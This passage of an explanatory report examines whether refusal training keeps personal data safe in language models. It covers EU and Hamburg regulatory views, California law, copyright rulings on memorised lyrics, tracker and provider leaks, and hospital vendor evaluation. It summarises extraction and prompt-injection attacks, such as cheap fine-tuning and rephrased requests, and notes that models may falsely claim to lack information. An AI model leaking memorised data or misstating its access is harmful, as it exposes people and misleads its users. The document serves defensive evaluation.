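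The developer has to show that its model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. The clinic also has duties if it uses a supplier's model that retains personal data. Regulators should check whether the clinic appropriately assessed how the supplier obtained the data, and they should expect a more detailed assessment if the clinic's use of the model is riskier.

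### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took a very different position. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. If a developer broke the law in training a model, that doesn't make it unlawful for others to use it.

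The authority's main argument is about tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model's weights reflect how likely such fragments are to follow one another. The authority considers these patterns of language, not information about Mia Müller. It says they lack the targeted link to a person that the EU's Court of Justice has found in exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore all the training data from a model.

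This argument is weaker than it looks. The individual letters in a text file also relate to nobody, but the file contains personal data because someone can read them in the right order. Even if most of the training data is permanently lost, the patient's privacy still depends on whether anyone can recover her number.

The authority also argued that extraction may not be a reasonable means of identifying someone. Under EU case law, regulators disregard means that are illegal or that take disproportionate time, money and labor, and the authority thought attacks on models might be both. It said attackers need expertise, and need the training data to tell a memorized answer from an invented one. It had a good point about chance matches, which Luo and colleagues' later results on email addresses support. But its claim about effort is hard to defend now that Nasr and colleagues have fine-tuned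 GPT-3.5 to release training text for about $3. An attacker can also check a phone number by calling it, without seeing the training data.

MoFo's *Do LLMs store personal data?* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that Denmark's authority shares Hamburg's position. Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data*, from another law firm, takes a middle view. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use a revealing prompt in each application. On that view, refusal training could change a model's legal status if nobody would plausibly write the prompts that still worked. That may be true of a tool for the clinic's staff but not of a public chat window, where a patient's former partner may spend days trying different prompts.

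Although neither the Hamburg paper nor the EDPB's opinion is a court ruling, the opinion is later and was meant to give the national regulators a common position. A company that relied on Hamburg's view alone would therefore be taking a risk.

### Declining to output a record and erasing it

Under certain conditions, the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a clinic deletes someone's number from its database, no query to that database can return it. Training a model to decline requests for the number makes it harder to get, but the supplier may still hold it in every copy of the weights. Someone could then extract it by stealing the weights, rewording the request, or training the model further.

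In Hamburg's view, the model contains nothing to erase, so an erasure request can concern only inputs and outputs. A refusal or filter that reliably kept the number out of answers might then fully satisfy the request. In the EDPB's view, it would do so only if it helped make the model anonymous, which is difficult when the test includes direct access to the weights.

Many developers justify training on personal data by their "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB accepts that output filters, and later training that tries to "remove or suppress" personal data, can reduce the risk to those people and help tip the balance in the developer's favor. But it warns developers not to confuse these extra measures with what the law already requires.

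If a developer processed the data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the training data. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. Regulators may also consider whether retraining would be enough.

France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in 2025 that broadly follows the EDPB. The CNIL expects developers to test their models with extraction attacks, and it treats a model as subject to the GDPR unless the chance of recovering personal data is insignificant. It also accepts that safeguards around such a model can make extraction through the finished product so unlikely that the GDPR may not apply to use of the product, even though it still applies to the model. The clinic's assistant and the model inside it could therefore have different legal status.

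On erasure, the CNIL favors retraining where that is proportionate and otherwise accepts robust output filters. It prefers filters that block personal data in general to filters that rely on a list of people who have complained, since such a list would be a new collection of sensitive records.

The GDPR's security rule is more favorable to refusals because it requires protection appropriate to the risk rather than perfect protection. Refusal training can count as one measure among several, even though the data remains in the model. But a clinic that relied only on refusals to keep patients from seeing each other's records would struggle to justify that as appropriate, since access control is standard and more reliable.

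The EU may also change what counts as personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company does. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt this change. The change would matter most for records without names. If a model gives a phone number with its owner's full name, the company running the model can already identify the owner.

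### California's definition

An August 2024 Bloomberg Tax headline, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, warned that Hamburg's view could divide US and EU regulators. A month later, California settled part of the question by enacting Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008), in force since January 2025. The bill amended the state's consumer privacy act so that the formats in which personal information can exist include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

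A system that usually declines to reveal a phone number may still be capable of revealing it. On a plain reading, the definition therefore still covers a system trained to refuse, unless the training makes the output impossible. The amendment sets no limit on the effort involved, so a company could argue that a number that appears only after thousands of requests shouldn't count. The amendment also refers to systems, not models, so a supplier might claim that its output filter makes the system incapable of revealing a number that the model inside could reveal.

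The definition gives individuals limited protection. California's act excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. Someone whose number a crawler copied from a web page may therefore have no right to have it deleted. The act also exempts most medical records, which fall under other privacy laws.

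### The Munich rulings on song lyrics

Courts have examined memorization most closely in copyright cases. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and received recognizable versions of them without the chatbot searching the web. In November 2025, a Munich regional court ruled for GEMA on most points in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025).

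The court prohibited OpenAI from copying the lyrics inside its language models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in a separate order prohibited it from reproducing them in answers. If a model had memorized the songs but always declined to recite them, OpenAI would comply with the order about answers but still violate the one about models.

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. The court held that lyrics that can be recovered from a model's weights meet this definition. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards part of the recording. OpenAI objected that nobody could identify specific data in the model that represented a song. The court answered that this was not required, and it left open exactly how memorization works.

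The court also held that a copy can exist even if it is difficult to reach, for example if reading it requires full access to the model's weights. (The judgment cites a legal commentary that disagrees.) On this reasoning, refusals don't affect whether the model contains a copy.

Refusal training can hide evidence that a model contains a copy of a text without removing the copy. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the evidence was a comparison of the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, and the court ruled out chance because the texts were long and complex. If ChatGPT had refused every request, GEMA would have had no answers to compare. The court noted that researchers can also look for memorization by measuring how certain a model is of its output, but a company can withhold the probabilities they need.

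Refusals may also affect who is responsible for an output. OpenAI accused GEMA of provoking the answers, and showed how a user could do so with a riddle of 13 tasks whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output, but it found GEMA's simple questions nothing like the riddle and held OpenAI responsible. A company whose model had refused until somebody used an elaborate trick would presumably have a better defense.

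In the case, OpenAI distinguished between suppressing text and removing it. The company told the court that it repeatedly adjusts its models' weights after the main training to prevent unwanted outputs, including text that matches the training data. It said it couldn't prevent such outputs completely, because training can't be undone and research had not yet made it possible to unlearn specific content. It warned that an order against copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany.

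On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, English translation). It again prohibited copies in the model and, separately, copies in the output. GEMA's side had prompted Suno with each song's original lyrics, title and style between 4 and 176 times, and submitted the results that most clearly showed copying. GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards addressed only regurgitation (output that repeats training data) and left the memorized music in the model.

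Neither ruling is final. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music site's report on the Suno decision, OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the time. The law professor Förster (2026) notes in lecture slides on the OpenAI case that some legal scholars agree with the court that a model can contain a copy.

### Fair use and safeguards in the United States

US courts have mostly considered whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which makes some copying lawful without permission. In two cases from June 2025, California judges found that training on books was fair use, and both judges looked at what the models output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and the judge noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to stop such copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, tests meant to make Meta's Llama models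 repeat the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them.

Liu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from novels, argue that their results undermine a key premise of such rulings. They write that AI companies have assured courts that their models don't store training data, and that alignment, instructions to the model and output filters block word-for-word copying. If customers can undo those protections by fine-tuning, courts should give the assurances less weight. A court that relies on safeguards should know whether those safeguards were tested only on the ordinary chatbot or also on versions that customers can train. The results don't show that the judges got either case wrong on the evidence before them.

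In New York, OpenAI and several news organizations are disputing how often ChatGPT repeats the news organizations' articles. Both sides asked for a ruling without a trial on September 4, 2026, and *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes their evidence. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. The *New York Times*'s side reported almost the same figure, 0.00011%.

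The news organizations' experts also tried to extract articles. They sent more than 250 million prompts, using models that OpenAI hasn't released to the public and configurations available only to developers. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in the case and, on average, less than 4.4% of each.

The rate from deliberate extraction measures what a determined attacker with unusual access can get. The rate from conversations measures what users usually get, so it is more relevant to whether ChatGPT is replacing newspapers, because few people would send millions of prompts to avoid a subscription. It is less reassuring as a measure of security, since at 24 cases in 20 million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The experts were also searching for news articles, so their rates don't measure how often ChatGPT gives out private phone numbers.

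### How easy extraction must be

US courts had not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work when the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper took up the question in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They point out that weights hold statistical relationships that may or may not produce a given text, and that neither the copyright statute nor earlier cases settle whether this counts as a copy. They expect courts to decide by function, finding a copy only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley has represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

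Under this test, refusal training could help decide whether a model legally contains a copy. Extracting *Harry Potter* looks straightforward with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which continued the text when Ahmed and colleagues asked, but not with GPT-4.1, which took thousands of attempts and then stopped after a chapter. Two models that had memorized the same text could have different legal status because one refuses more often. A customer could even change a model's status with a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning that adds none of the book to the model.

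The Munich court's approach avoids this problem because it counts a copy no matter how hard it is to read. Liu and colleagues likewise take their results as evidence that weights store retrievable copies. But if extraction counts no matter how much effort it takes, a company can never prove by testing that its model contains no copies, since a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Courts would also have to separate what came from the model from what the attacker supplied, because a user who asks for enough small pieces can get a model to assemble a text it has never memorized, as in OpenAI's riddle.

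### From song lyrics to phone numbers

The Munich court found that a model's weights can hold lyrics in recoverable form, and they can hold a patient's phone number in the same way. But the court's legal conclusion doesn't automatically apply to personal data, because a phone number isn't a creative work, and whether a model contains a copy under copyright law is a different question from whether it contains information relating to a person.

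Memorization of personal data would also be harder to prove than memorization of song lyrics, because a model can guess an email address or a short number but not several verses of a song. A patient trying to prove memorization would need a negative control, which would be harder to run if the model refused her questions.

Averages matter less in privacy law than in fair use cases. A low rate of copying can help an AI company show that it isn't harming a newspaper's market. But a patient whose employer learns about her treatment is harmed even if such disclosures are rare, and the EDPB's test applies to each person separately.

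Data protection law also covers personal data that a model infers rather than memorizes, which the lyrics cases did not involve. The EDPB notes that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model because of these statistical inferences. A chatbot that wrongly describes a named woman as pregnant may therefore be producing personal data about her, even though it did not memorize the claim. It avoids that disclosure if it declines to answer.

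The dispute about weights doesn't affect the clinic's database or its saved conversations. Both contain the patient's number as ordinary text linked to her name, and that is personal data even on Hamburg's view. If she has a right to erasure, the clinic has to delete those records, regardless of whether its assistant would disclose the number.

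## What companies and users wrongly conclude from a refusal

A regulator can order a developer to hand over its test records, but companies and users mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes and how the chatbot behaves when they try it. They can see a refusal within seconds, though few ever see the training files, the storage or the supplier contracts.

### What developers tell customers

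OpenAI and Anthropic both list refusal training among their privacy protections. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* includes it on the same page as encryption and the option to delete chats. The company trains its models "to decline when asked for private information about real people". Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* uses stronger wording, stating that training teaches Claude "to not disclose or repeat personal data" from its training set, "even if prompted". A customer could easily mistake this description of the training's purpose for a promise about its result.

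Both companies also publish the limits of their protections. The section on protecting personal information in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions no exceptions, but a later section on legal rights says that answers "may sometimes include personal information" about people who appear several times on the public internet. Anthropic's notice on model training says that steps such as removing duplicates "can help reduce the likelihood" that a model reproduces its training data. It also says that the company may not always be able to correct factual errors Claude makes about a person.

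A diagram from OpenAI (2025) shows refusals both as a stage of training and as a safeguard in the finished product. It also includes a tool that masks personal details before training, and an offer to remove people's data "from model outputs". This wording does not make clear whether anything changes in the weights.

Readers go wrong when they assume that every item in the lists on these pages does the same job, as if declining to give out a phone number were equivalent to masking it before training. The pages contain no claim that refusal training deletes anything.

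### "It refused, so it doesn't have the data"

Some of the developers' explanations encourage this conclusion. OpenAI tells users that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on" and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain ideas without reciting the textbook. Anthropic's statement that models "do not store text like a database" is accurate, but OpenAI's broader statement is hard to reconcile with the extraction experiments, or with the 24 word-for-word copies of news articles that its own expert found in ChatGPT conversations.

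Personal data gets into training sets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, the web archive in which researchers had found working passwords. OpenAI may also have used ChatGPT conversations, depending on each user's settings. The company filters this material to "reduce" personal information, but does not claim to remove it all. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* notes that researchers have found US Social Security numbers in some training data.

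A refusal is poor evidence of whether a model has memorized personal data, because it depends mainly on the kind of request. OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private details "even if that data exists online", and a model may also refuse to give the address of somebody who doesn't exist. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has memorized her address. If it has, it refuses her request 99% of the time, and if it hasn't, 97% of the time. After a refusal, the chance rises only to 10.2%. If the two refusal rates were equal, it would stay at 10%.

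Models also sometimes phrase a refusal as "I don't have access to that information". They generate this sentence the same way as any other, so it may be false. In a system that retrieves documents, the software's log of what it fetched is much better evidence of what the model had access to.

### "It refused, so nobody can get the data"

Developers' more detailed documents give a better idea of how misleading a refusal rate can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, includes two results for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack used in EchoLeak. In OpenAI's internal test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers got 15 attempts at each scenario, and the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

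The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts explains only part of the gap. But even if the 99.79% figure applied independently to every attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. A customer who saw only the first figure would expect much better protection than one who saw both.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would leak data during office tasks it had deliberately made confusing. Astra's leak rate was 4.3%. By default, the product instructs the model to get the user's approval before certain actions. These instructions cut Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8% but did not lower Astra's, which was 4.5% with them. Everyday rates are probably lower, since the tasks were adversarial.

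The high refusal rates in the same document don't show that personal data is protected either. OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, and none of those categories is about phone numbers or medical records. The company cautions that even if the model broke no restrictions in its tests, it might break them elsewhere.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives similar security guidance to companies that build on these models. Its entry *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers both the model and the application around it. A Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM02:2025 機密情報の開示 (Sensitive Information Disclosure)*, includes the advice on system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Operators can use them to restrict what the model discloses, but the model may not always follow them,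 and attackers may get around the restriction.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says operators shouldn't treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and should keep passwords out of it. According to the cloud company Akamai, OWASP's 2026 list keeps sensitive information disclosure in the top two and widens the entry on system prompts into "Hidden Context Exposure".

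OWASP's warnings are about instructions, but the same reasoning applies to refusal training. According to a summary by the security company Darktrace, a NIST profile treats not only the model but also prompts, training data, document stores and suppliers as possible points of attack.

SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* concludes that "there's no guaranteed way to make LLMs keep secrets". That is a fair summary for secrets already in the weights or the context.

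### "It is careful with other people's secrets, so mine are safe with it"

When a chatbot refuses to give out a stranger's address, it is limiting what it tells users about other people. One of the principles Anthropic has used in training, for example, is to choose the response with the least confidential information "belonging to others". Someone who sees such a refusal may feel safer telling the chatbot about an illness, even though their messages go to a company's servers whatever the model replies, often through several other companies on the way.

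Some chatbot web pages send users' text to outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stony Brook University, examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including ones for health, legal and educational questions. The researchers modified a browser to record which user action triggered each transfer of data. On 21 of the sites, outside tracking companies received the titles of conversations, and on nine they received users' exact prompts. Many sites also sent trackers the user's email address, which can tie a conversation to a named person.

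A conversation title written by the software, such as "Coping with a bipolar diagnosis", can reveal a lot. The trackers can also receive a question that the model refuses to answer, since the page's scripts don't depend on the answer.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied nine prominent services on the web and on phones. Several sent titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with a persistent identifier. Some services also gave conversations web addresses that anyone could open, so a tracker that received the address could read the entire conversation.

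Users can create such an address themselves without realizing who may find it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude conversations had appeared in Google's search results. Claude's chats are private by default, but sharing one creates a copy at its own web address, and users had chosen to share these. Google soon stopped showing the links, but many still worked for anyone who already had them.

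Other leaks come from companies between the user and the model's developer. One such company, 302.ai, sells access to models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), Cybernews researchers found in October 2026 that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in storage open to anyone on the internet. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses. Some logs came from the customer service chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. The company took the files offline after the researchers contacted it, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

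A similar mistake in another app exposed far more people. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* describes how the maker of Chat & Ask AI misconfigured a database and exposed the complete chat histories of 25 million people. A more cautious model would not have helped in either case, because the logs were ordinary files.

The security company Dragos looked for unnoticed leaks by planting canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in about two million prompts to AI services (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). Each prompt had its own tokens, so Dragos could match a used token to the prompt it came from (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026).

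Moore reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored customers' "zero data retention" settings, which are supposed to stop providers from keeping prompts. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, outsiders opened the planted links and tried the planted passwords for Amazon's cloud service. This shows that someone read the prompts, which is stronger evidence of harm than an open database that nobody may have found. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to companies running AI models, has since removed three providers.

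Misunderstandings about memory make it harder for users to judge these risks. A chatbot's underlying model almost never changes as people talk to it, and a chatbot that seems to remember someone is usually using saved notes. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) describe a common belief that the model does change, but they give no figures for how many people hold it.

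A user might open a new chat, ask "What do you know about my health?", and take "Nothing" to mean that the information is gone. That answer can be correct about what is in the model's context while the provider still stores every earlier conversation. Loomba and Leong point out that saved information is usually in storage that the company can search, so the company can find and delete it much more easily than information in the model's weights. An attacker who gains access to that storage can search it just as easily.

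### A hospital and a 99% refusal rate

Suppose a hospital is buying an AI assistant for patients and staff, and the vendor reports that the assistant refused 99% of improper requests in privacy tests. The vendor sent 2,000 of these requests, such as "What medication is my neighbor taking?", once each, and the assistant answered 20.

If the requests were a fair sample of what people will ask, this result supports the useful claim that the assistant will refuse nearly all plain requests of this kind. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.6% to 1.5%. If patients and staff make 500 such requests a month, the hospital should expect around five to succeed.

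The hospital should ask to see the 20 failures, which are more informative than the 1,980 refusals. If all 20 came from people claiming to be a patient's daughter, anyone who makes that claim may have a good chance of getting an answer. The hospital should also ask whether the test system held any patient records, because an assistant connected to an empty database can't reveal a diagnosis even if it tries to answer. An assistant that refused everything would score 100%, so the hospital also needs to know how often this one refuses a doctor with a proper reason to ask.

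Other claims that a salesperson might attach to the 99% need separate evidence:

| Claim | Does the 99% support it? | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses most plain requests for other patients' details | Yes, for requests like those tested | The test requests and the 20 failures |
| The weights contain no patient data | No | An inventory of all data used in training and fine-tuning |
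| Nobody can extract patient data from the weights | No | Extraction tests with many attempts, repeated after every fine-tuning |
| Patients can't reach each other's records | No | Permission tests that check what the software fetches |
| A malicious email can't make the assistant send records out | No | Injection tests with many attempts, and limits on where the assistant can send data |
| Nobody keeps or reuses the conversations | No | Retention terms for the vendor and each of its suppliers |
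| Outside companies can't read the conversations | No | A check of what the web page sends to trackers, and a list of suppliers |

The inventory should cover data from the vendor's earlier customers, because a model fine-tuned on another hospital's letters may have memorized some of them. It should record where each dataset came from, whether it contained patient details, and who still has a copy. The inventory can show whether the vendor added anything about the hospital's patients, but it can't rule out that the developer's original web data included something about them.

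For the extraction tests, the vendor could plant invented patients with random phone numbers in a test copy of the fine-tuning data, then try to recover the numbers using varied wording and thousands of attempts. The vendor has to repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning because leakage can rise while the refusal rate stays the same. Leaving patient records out of fine-tuning is still safer than relying on tests that found no leaks.

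Testers should judge permissions by which documents the system fetches and ignore what the assistant says. A tester logs in as one invented patient, asks about another, and checks the log of fetched documents. If the other patient's record appears there, the access control has failed, even if the assistant refused to discuss it. The tester should repeat this with staff accounts, including one for a nurse who has just changed departments.

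A company that promises not to train on conversations may still keep them, so the retention terms need careful reading. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats unless the customer joins a special program, but it may train on material submitted as feedback. A nurse who clicks thumbs down on a bad summary could send a patient's details to the developer for training. The hospital could ask the vendor to remove the feedback buttons.

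The terms also have to bind every company that handles the prompts, including any marketplace the vendor uses to find cheap computing power. Because Dragos found providers that ignored retention settings, the hospital could plant its own canary tokens in test conversations and keep them active after signing the contract. An alarm from a token would show that someone had read a conversation they had no reason to see, though the lack of an alarm proves little.
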